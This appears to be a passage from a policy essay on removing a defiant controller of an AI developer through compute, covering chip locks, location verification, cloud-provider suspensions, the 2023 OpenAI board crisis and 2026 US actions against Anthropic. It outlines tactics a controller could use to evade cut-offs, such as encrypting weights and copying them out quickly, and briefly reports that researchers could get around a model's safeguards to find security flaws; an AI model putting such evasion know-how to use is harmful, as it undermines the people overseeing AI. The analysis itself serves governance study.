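
A controller that resisted removal would possess the chips and have a strong motive to tamper with them. Ansari divides potential attackers into three tiers. Ordinary companies would mostly look for software flaws, which designers can largely prevent with known techniques. Better-funded groups could also attack the hardware, and states with specialised laboratories could take chips apart and alter them one at a time. Ansari argues that even a state couldn't do this to thousands of chips, so the more worrying possibility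 is that it would compromise their design or manufacture in advance.

Ansari concludes that imperfect locks are enough if they make cheating cost more than compliance for the first two tiers and at least leave evidence of tampering by states. International nuclear inspectors similarly rely on detecting violations. That standard makes sense for a treaty, because the parties want to appear compliant. It is much less useful for removing a controller who is already refusing openly and has little to lose by being caught.

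The small number of chips needed to run a model also weakens the argument that attacks don't scale. A controller who unlocked a few dozen chips could keep running an existing model. Even if a lock held on 99.9 per cent of a large fleet, enough chips would be left unlocked to do this.

### Finding a chip and stopping it

The debate in Washington over controlling chips after sale has mostly focused on smuggling, and therefore on where chips are. The researcher Erich Grunewald describes the favoured method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*: a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay.

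No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back, a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds proves that the chip is within 150*t* kilometres. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away and can't be in China. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

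The method can show that a chip is nearby, but if a chip doesn't answer, the method can't locate it and only gives inspectors a reason to go and look. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends combining the method with physical inspections as the most robust approach. It describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. An earlier study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that the software system alone would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

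Finding the chips is rarely the difficulty in removing a controller, because most chips sit in large, well-known data centres. Location checks might help to find chips that the controller had moved elsewhere, if the controller allowed the chips to respond to them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking can't work at scale and that a chip's location means little unless you know who is using it. The second point clearly applies here, because a defiant controller's chips may be exactly where they should be.

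A location check could also work as a kind of expiring licence. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would not run unless they could verify that they were near a trusted landmark. The landmark's operator could then stop a chip by no longer confirming its location.

The American bill on chip security would not require a way to switch chips off remotely. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The bill's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. The department could choose location signals, but could also accept periodic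 audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move the chips first.

That version covers only chips that go to foreign countries or move within them. It would not cover most of the world's AI computing power, which is in the United States.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. In July, members of Congress had moved to put it and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for them (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures (Faisal, 2026,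 *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The final text was still unpublished on 4 December.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill and former physicist who has designed chips, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

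Products from Nvidia, the leading chip designer, support Foster's account and suggest that tracking chips is feasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The company has not said when the requirement will start. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and checks their location using server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

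Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster planned both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. Foster now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. If the check happened only at start-up, a controller could avoid it for as long as its machines ran without a restart.

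### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia has publicly opposed remote switches since the summer of 2025. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to get in. The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, and American experts who had reportedly said that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door.

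Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that any switch an outsider can use is a weakness that hackers and hostile states can also use. The post's main example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in it, few people wanted to buy it, and the government gave up on it. Reber accepted software that finds or wipes a lost phone, but only because the phone's owner chooses to install it and controls it. He warned that a permanent hardware switch outside the owner's control would damage trust in American technology.

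Supporters of the Chip Security Act defended tracking in their reply, but said they didn't want kill switches either. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A company could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could still require one in another law.

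Petrie and colleagues have a better answer to the accusation of a secret back door. Their design would be fully open source, so a Chinese buyer could inspect the same plans as an American regulator. Expiring licences also avoid part of the danger that Reber described. A hacker who broke into a system that sends stop commands could shut down every chip at once. With expiring licences, stealing a licensing key would let a hacker defeat the lock by issuing false permissions that keep chips running, but not cancel permissions the chips already had. An attack on the licensing service could still stop everyone's renewals. Longer licences would give the service more time to recover, but they would also let a defiant controller keep running its chips for longer after renewals were refused.

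Openness would still leave someone abroad deciding whether the chip runs. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote disablement, ahead of the engineering, and expects many chip-importing states to find it unacceptable. Such states might react as China did in the H20 affair, when its regulator summoned Nvidia over a switch that nobody had publicly shown to exist. A government that thinks it might one day be the defiant controller has a strong reason to stockpile unlicensed chips now and to pay more for domestic ones later, even if they are slower.

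## Can cloud providers cut a controller off?

A cloud provider can already stop its tenants' machines remotely, which no chipmaker can yet do to its customers' machines. In the invented example, 60 of the controller's 100 units are in rented machines, 40 at Cloud X and 20 at Cloud Y.

### How a suspension works

A tenant's engineers rarely see the machines they rent. They send requests over a network to start a server, open a file or give a colleague access, and the provider's software checks each request against a record of who may do what. The provider controls this record, the servers, the discs and the cables, so it can act at any of these four points.

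- *Accounts.* It cancels the tenant's passwords and access keys. Nobody can give new instructions, but jobs that have already started may carry on.
- *Network.* It blocks traffic in and out. The model stops answering its users, and nobody can copy files off the machines.
- *Storage.* It locks the tenant's files, including the saved weights, without deleting them.
- *Machines.* It stops the servers or turns off their power.

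Each step can take minutes, and providers routinely suspend customers who stop paying or whose accounts are hacked. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates this kind of cut-off as "highly feasible". The order matters when removing a controller, because its staff may have time to copy the weights from storage if the provider shuts down the machines first. Cutting the network first keeps the weights inside the data centre.

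The provider can't recall a copy of the weights that the controller already keeps elsewhere. It may also be unable to use the copy it has. If the tenant encrypted the weights and kept the key, the provider can't read them. Even if it could, it would need a licence from the model's owner and engineers who know how to run the model.

Some products further weaken a provider's power to cut a controller off, and a controller who expected to be removed would want them. In the UK House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, said that customers worried about data security could add their own encryption. When the committee's chair asked about the US government suspending cloud services, Milward mentioned Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that can run some kinds of work for a time without a connection to the company.

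A cloud provider can transfer an account to someone else, which cutting the electricity cannot do. If a company's board replaces its chief executive, the provider can cancel the old administrator's access and issue new credentials to the successor, leaving the files and machines unchanged. Arm waited nearly two years for a new company seal in China. A cloud provider could issue new credentials, the equivalent of that seal, in an afternoon, but it would first have to decide which of two rival groups was its customer.

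### Heim's case for using providers

Heim and colleagues want governments to give cloud providers a formal part in regulating AI, with four roles. They compare providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding, and to banks, which must watch for money laundering.

As *securers*, providers protect weights and other secrets from thieves. As *record keepers*, they track who uses how much compute, which they largely do already for billing. As *verifiers*, they check customers' identities and whether customers' work matches what they have declared. As *enforcers*, they limit or end access for customers who break the rules. A provider could also slow a customer down, stop a single job or impose a fine without ending access.

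The first three roles would also help with a removal. Billing records would show how much compute the controller had at each provider, and identity checks would make it harder to rent more under another name. Heim and colleagues also say that providers could base enforcement on outside information, such as intelligence from the police, so a removal order could in principle trigger it.

A cloud provider can probably tell training from inference and estimate how many calculations a job has used, but it can't tell which model is on the machines without access to the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues therefore judge that providers can cut off a particular customer but can't yet cut off a particular model. If someone helping the removed controller ran a copy of its weights from an ordinary business account, the provider would see one of thousands of customers doing inference.

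Customers can also split their work among providers. Under the regulation that Heim and colleagues have in mind, a developer might do this to keep each part of a training run below the reporting threshold. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) propose that providers share information about customers who come close to the threshold. Two providers could use a cryptographic technique called private set intersection to find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

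Anyone can find out without cryptography that a well-known AI company rents from both Cloud X and Cloud Y. But splitting its computing between them makes a controller harder to remove, because the providers have to act together. If Cloud X cuts it off alone, the controller still has 60 units and is warned to get its files out of Cloud Y. If both cut it off at the same moment, it is left with the 40 units at its own sites.

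The controller could then try to rent a little more computing power. Heim and Egan supported a limit of 10^26 operations for a training run, taken from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The eight-chip server that is enough to run Kimi K3 would need decades at full speed to perform that many. Checks designed to catch the training of a huge model would therefore miss a controller that was running an existing one. Heim and Egan also want the American government to monitor smaller customers, but through regional totals collected every six months, which would not reveal one rented server.

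Heim and colleagues would also apply their rules to companies that supply their own compute, so that a developer couldn't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. This makes sense for reporting, but using the rules to remove Google's board would mean ordering Google to cut off its own compute.

### Cut-offs under the terms of service

A provider needs legal grounds to suspend a customer. Standard cloud contracts typically allow suspension when the customer breaks acceptable-use rules, doesn't pay, endangers other customers or exposes the provider to legal trouble. A vote by an outside body to remove the customer's leadership isn't one of these grounds. The largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much freedom Microsoft or Amazon has to suspend them.

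Amazon's dispute with Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, shows how much power a cloud provider can have over a customer under an ordinary contract. Amazon stopped hosting Parler on 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol, saying Parler couldn't identify and remove posts that encouraged violence. According to *Parler's Amazon ban continues* (2021), Amazon later told a court that it had warned Parler about more than 100 violent threats before cutting it off. Parler, which reportedly had 15 million accounts, went offline and sued the next day.

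Parler argued that Amazon owed it thirty days to put things right and was really acting to help Twitter, a rival network. Parler didn't deny that users had posted content that broke Amazon's rules (Eric Goldman's blog, *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*). On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case went on. At that point Parler had only a bare-bones site on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). It returned properly in mid-February with a smaller American host.

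Amazon's cut-off took Parler offline at once, and Amazon never reversed it, but Parler was down for only about five weeks. A social network can run on ordinary servers, which many companies rent out. An AI developer that lost two-fifths of its compute during a chip shortage would take much longer to replace it. However, it could find enough chips to run a few copies of its model as easily as Parler found a web host.

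In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a far more powerful customer, the Israeli military intelligence unit Unit 8200. On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

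The investigators never looked at the unit's data, which Microsoft regards as private to the customer. They worked from Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records, and Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources had information the company couldn't get. Heim and colleagues describe the same blind spot. The cut-off was also narrow. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company continued to sell other services to the Israeli ministry of defence and gave it a chance to show that it had kept to the terms.

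The cut-off came seven weeks after the article. Within days of publication, the unit appears to have moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands, reportedly planning to put it on Amazon's cloud (the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*). Israeli officials said that they had backed up the data and that the military had lost no capability (Berger 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*), though they had an obvious reason to say so. The move may have caused some disruption, since in October 2026 the restrictions were reportedly complicating an American prosecution that relied on six recordings (The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect*).

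The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.5 terabytes, less than a five-thousandth of the data the unit reportedly moved. If the unit's transfer took a week, copying the weights out at the same speed would take about two minutes. A provider that investigates and hears the customer's side before suspending it is acting fairly, but will almost certainly be too late to stop the weights from being copied out.

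### Cut-offs under sanctions

Governments can give a provider legal grounds to cut off a customer when the contract doesn't. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft, an American company with a lot of business in Europe, then suspended Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other services. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and to software it had paid for in full, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

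According to Rediff (2025), Microsoft suspended the services on Monday 28 July, the court issued a notice to the company the same day, and the services were back at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing. Nayara said the court had disposed of the case in its favour, but Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that Nayara withdrew it. In either case, no judge ordered Microsoft to restore the services.

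The refinery did cut production that month, but that was because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts over the sanctions (Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025)). Losing its cloud for two days would hurt an AI company much more than losing email for two days hurts an oil refiner, because the AI company would have no product to sell.

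India, where Nayara operates and Microsoft has customers and staff, had not imposed the European sanctions. Microsoft told the Indian press that it was committed to its customers there and was still talking to the European Union, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. When a provider works in many countries, one may demand a cut-off while another tries to stop it, and the provider may reverse its initial decision.

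Accounts differ on who cut off the service in the other sanctions case. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Smith replied that Microsoft had never ended its services to the court (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Microsoft told the Danish press that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection".

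Those statements are compatible with the Associated Press report, since a company can disconnect one person and keep serving everyone else. In February 2026 Milward went further and told the British committee that the decision was the ICC's, "not Microsoft's". Microsoft then apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in this evidence and asked it to correct the record, but maintained that the court decides which of its staff have access (Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*). Who switched off the account remains unclear.

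The case comes closest to what a removal would need, because one person lost access and the institution kept working. But according to heise online, Microsoft reportedly adopted a new legal position afterwards, that it is only a technical platform and customers decide which of their employees can use it. If a provider took that position with a defiant controller, it would refer the removal order to whoever ran the customer's account, who would be the controller or someone loyal to the controller.

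### Five days at OpenAI

Amazon and Microsoft used their power in these cases to take something away. In November 2023 Microsoft had a bigger effect by offering something.

A non-profit board then controlled OpenAI and could dismiss the chief executive without giving investors a say. Microsoft had committed about 13 billion dollars to the company and was its exclusive cloud provider, but had no seat on the board.

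On Friday 17 November the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft found out only shortly before the public did. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chair. He and three senior researchers resigned that evening. On Saturday investors and senior staff pressed the board to bring Altman back.

On Sunday Altman came to the office for talks. They failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief. Just before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft with colleagues from OpenAI, and that Microsoft would give them whatever resources they needed. He added that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI.

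By Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the board resigned. The signatories said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, though he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. On Tuesday Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay, and late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat.

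An outside law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that OpenAI's board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. Altman had far fewer means of resisting than Allen Wu, who kept Arm China's seal and offices. The board still agreed to reinstate Altman within five days, even though it had the building, legal title to the models and a new chief executive in place.

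### How much did the compute matter?

The staff revolt probably mattered most. It began before Microsoft made any offer, with resignations on Friday and pressure from senior staff on Saturday. Without its staff, OpenAI would have had models but almost nobody to run or improve them. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at 86 billion dollars, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. The investors couldn't vote the directors out, but their planned purchase could give staff a strong reason to want Altman back.

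Microsoft's compute made the threat to leave much easier to believe. Other companies were offering jobs that week, and Salesforce promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. But frontier researchers need tens of thousands of chips, which a start-up would have needed months to get. Microsoft already had the chips and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher on the Monday that Microsoft had the people, compute, data and rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

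Microsoft never publicly threatened to cut OpenAI off, and such a threat would have been hard to believe. Microsoft had built its own AI products on OpenAI's models, so a suspension would have damaged its business and angered its customers. If the staff had stayed and accepted Shear, Microsoft would quite possibly have worked with him. If Microsoft had refused to hire anyone, the staff might still have won, but the directors could have waited to see how many would really resign without a comparable place to go. These alternatives can't be tested, but I think compute was only part of the reason the staff won. It turned their mass resignation from a threat to close OpenAI into a threat to rebuild it somewhere else.

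A provider can therefore defeat a valid removal without suspending any account or breaking any contract. Suppose the voting body in the invented example persuades Cloud Y to cut off the removed controller's 20 units. If Cloud X sides with the controller and offers it 20 more, the controller returns to its original capacity after some delay.

### When the landlord is also a shareholder

Which side a provider takes will depend partly on what it stands to lose. Parler was a small and embarrassing customer for Amazon. The large AI developers are among cloud providers' biggest customers, and several providers own stakes in them.

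When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further 250 billion dollars' worth of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic. In 2024 Microsoft mostly backed OpenAI and the other two mostly backed Anthropic, but the investments now overlap. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to 5 billion dollars in Anthropic, which promised to spend 30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to 50 billion in OpenAI.

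A cloud provider's shares in an AI developer can matter more to it than the rent the developer pays. Suppose Cloud X owns a quarter of a developer worth 400 billion dollars and collects 15 billion a year in rent from it. If investors thought that removing the controller would reduce the developer's value by a tenth, Cloud X would expect to lose 10 billion on its shares, equal to eight months' rent, even if the successor kept renting every machine. It would have good reason to delay, ask for a court order and lobby for a compromise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all investors in Anthropic, kept selling its models to non-military customers after the Pentagon blacklisted the company in 2026.

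The same shareholding could also give a provider a reason to cut the controller off. A shareholder cares more about the company's value than about who runs it. Microsoft backed Altman in 2023 because it thought OpenAI was worth little without him and the staff who would follow him. If a defiant controller were driving away customers and engineers, Cloud X would lose money every week the controller stayed, and it might welcome the voting body's request as an excuse to act.

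## Can a host government order the cut-off?

A cloud provider can refuse a voting body that it has no legal duty to obey, but refusing the state where its data centres stand is much harder. In 2026 the American government acted twice against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In February the Pentagon tried to stop every company that works with the military from dealing with Anthropic, and in June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models. These cases are the best evidence so far of how fast a host state can act against a leading AI developer and how far its courts will let it go, although the government wasn't trying to replace the people who run Anthropic in either dispute.

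### The export letter of June 2026

In a letter signed on 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

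According to press reports, Amazon's chief executive had warned senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, users could get the models to find unknown security flaws and write working attacks on them. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main data-centre providers and investors, so it could have applied pressure itself, but the stop came from the government. Anthropic considered the weaknesses in its safeguards minor and common to other companies' models.

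Anthropic complied within hours. It said it couldn't block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign staff work on it again, but did not exempt Fable 5. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

The government never published the first letter or explained it publicly, so outsiders had little basis for judging the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written soon after the withdrawal, had to infer the legal basis from press reports that Lutnick had issued the letter. Commerce regularly sends private notices of this kind, known as "is-informed" letters, to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These letters normally restrict dealings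 with particular customers, but this one applied to every foreigner in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

### How strong was the legal basis?

Commerce relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

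Mayer Brown finds several weaknesses in how Commerce used them. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud isn't an export, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't have it. And a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries is an odd basis for denying access to a Canadian office worker. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

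A defiant controller could have made all these arguments in court and might well have won, but the order took effect within hours and a lawsuit takes weeks at best.

The letter was also narrower than its effect suggests, because it restricted who could use the models but did not stop the machines from running them. Anthropic kept its weights and chips, and could lawfully have kept serving Americans if it had been able to tell them apart from other users. A controller who expected such a letter could check users' nationality in advance and keep serving domestic customers. The rule about employees might do more damage, because a company that relies on foreign researchers could lose much of its technical staff at once.

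If Anthropic had refused, Commerce could not have switched anything off itself, but it could have asked prosecutors to act, since a wilful violation of the export rules can mean up to 20 years in prison. The rules also forbid anyone to store, finance or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to. Anthropic's cloud providers would therefore have risked prosecution by continuing to host the models. That threat could have led them to stop, though only if the courts accepted that giving someone access to a model is an export.

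The letter may also have made formal orders less necessary, because a company that has just seen a rival lose its best models is likely to take a request seriously. On 26 June, with Anthropic's models still restricted, OpenAI released its next models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. A June executive order had set up a framework for such cooperation and called it voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

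### A boycott announced on social media

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it didn't think Claude was safe for either purpose.

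The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, excluding it from defence work, or declare it essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th.

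The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for those that depended on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

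Read literally, this was an order to cut off Anthropic's computing power. Amazon and Google, which supplied most of it, both sell cloud services to the military, as does Microsoft. All three would have had to stop hosting Anthropic or give up their defence work, and any chip supplier with military customers would have had to stop selling to Anthropic. Full compliance would have left one of the world's leading AI developers with almost no machines, though Hegseth didn't mention data centres.

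After Hegseth's post, Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept offering Claude to customers outside defence, and Anthropic kept its servers. The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, was much narrower than his post. It excluded Anthropic from supplying products for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor.

At a hearing on 24 March the government's lawyer agreed that the ban on commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all". He knew of no statute that would authorise it. When the judge asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer said he didn't know. The government still refused to accept an injunction against the ban, because the Pentagon was "continuing to assess the situation".

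An order without legal force can still frighten people. Several agencies began dropping Claude on the day of the posts. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-military agency. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced the ban by quietly declining to renew contracts with anyone who ignored it.

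A government that is a big enough customer can therefore put pressure on a controller's suppliers without any statute. In this case, agencies and smaller firms complied, but the companies that owned the machines did not. Those companies hosted Anthropic and held shares in it, so they had a lot to lose by obeying. A smaller cloud provider that depended on defence contracts might have cut Anthropic off the same weekend.

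### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes and challenges to one of them must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, 27 days after the posts, but delayed her order for a week so that the government could appeal. If the cloud firms had obeyed Hegseth on the first day, Anthropic could have been without most of its compute for nearly five weeks before the order took effect.

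Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The ban on commercial activity was the easiest part, since the government had conceded that no statute supported it and had stopped defending it. The designation relied on section 3252 of the military code, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He hadn't explained why milder measures wouldn't be enough, and the risk assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, instead of the intelligence official named in the regulations.

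Lin also ruled that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included an email of 4 March, the day after the designation, in which Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. She cancelled the designation and the boycott and barred the government from enforcing them, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. She also refused a seven-day suspension of this final ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

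The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the other designation, which Hegseth had made under section 4713 of the procurement code (text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets its AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

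Those two, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the designation on 25 September. This statute's wording helped the government, because its list of risks ends with "manipulate" where section 3252 has "subvert". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, thinks this turns a law against spies into a way to put pressure on suppliers.

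Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that under the majority's definition, any supplier willing and able to enforce an inconvenient contract term would count as a risk.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's opinions, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, Thayer makes a similar case against Lin's decision, arguing that it gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of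 its product (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). But the Pentagon could have dealt with that uncertainty by buying from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

Neither ruling is settled. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*). The government's appeal against Lin's earlier order was also pending in October.

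Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, but it can't make those contractors stop dealing with Anthropic. Lin struck down the power that would have taken away Anthropic's machines, leaving the Pentagon with one that takes away customers.

A host state might still be able to order cloud providers to drop a controller. The boycott failed because no law authorised it, and Congress could pass such a law. The free-speech ruling depended on evidence that officials wanted to punish a critic. A government that was enforcing a valid removal and was careful about what it posted would have a much better case.

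### Who depended on whom?

Michael originally argued for the designation on the grounds that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government dropped this claim during the lawsuit. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't view, alter or shut it down. Anthropic can only offer a new version, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to use it.

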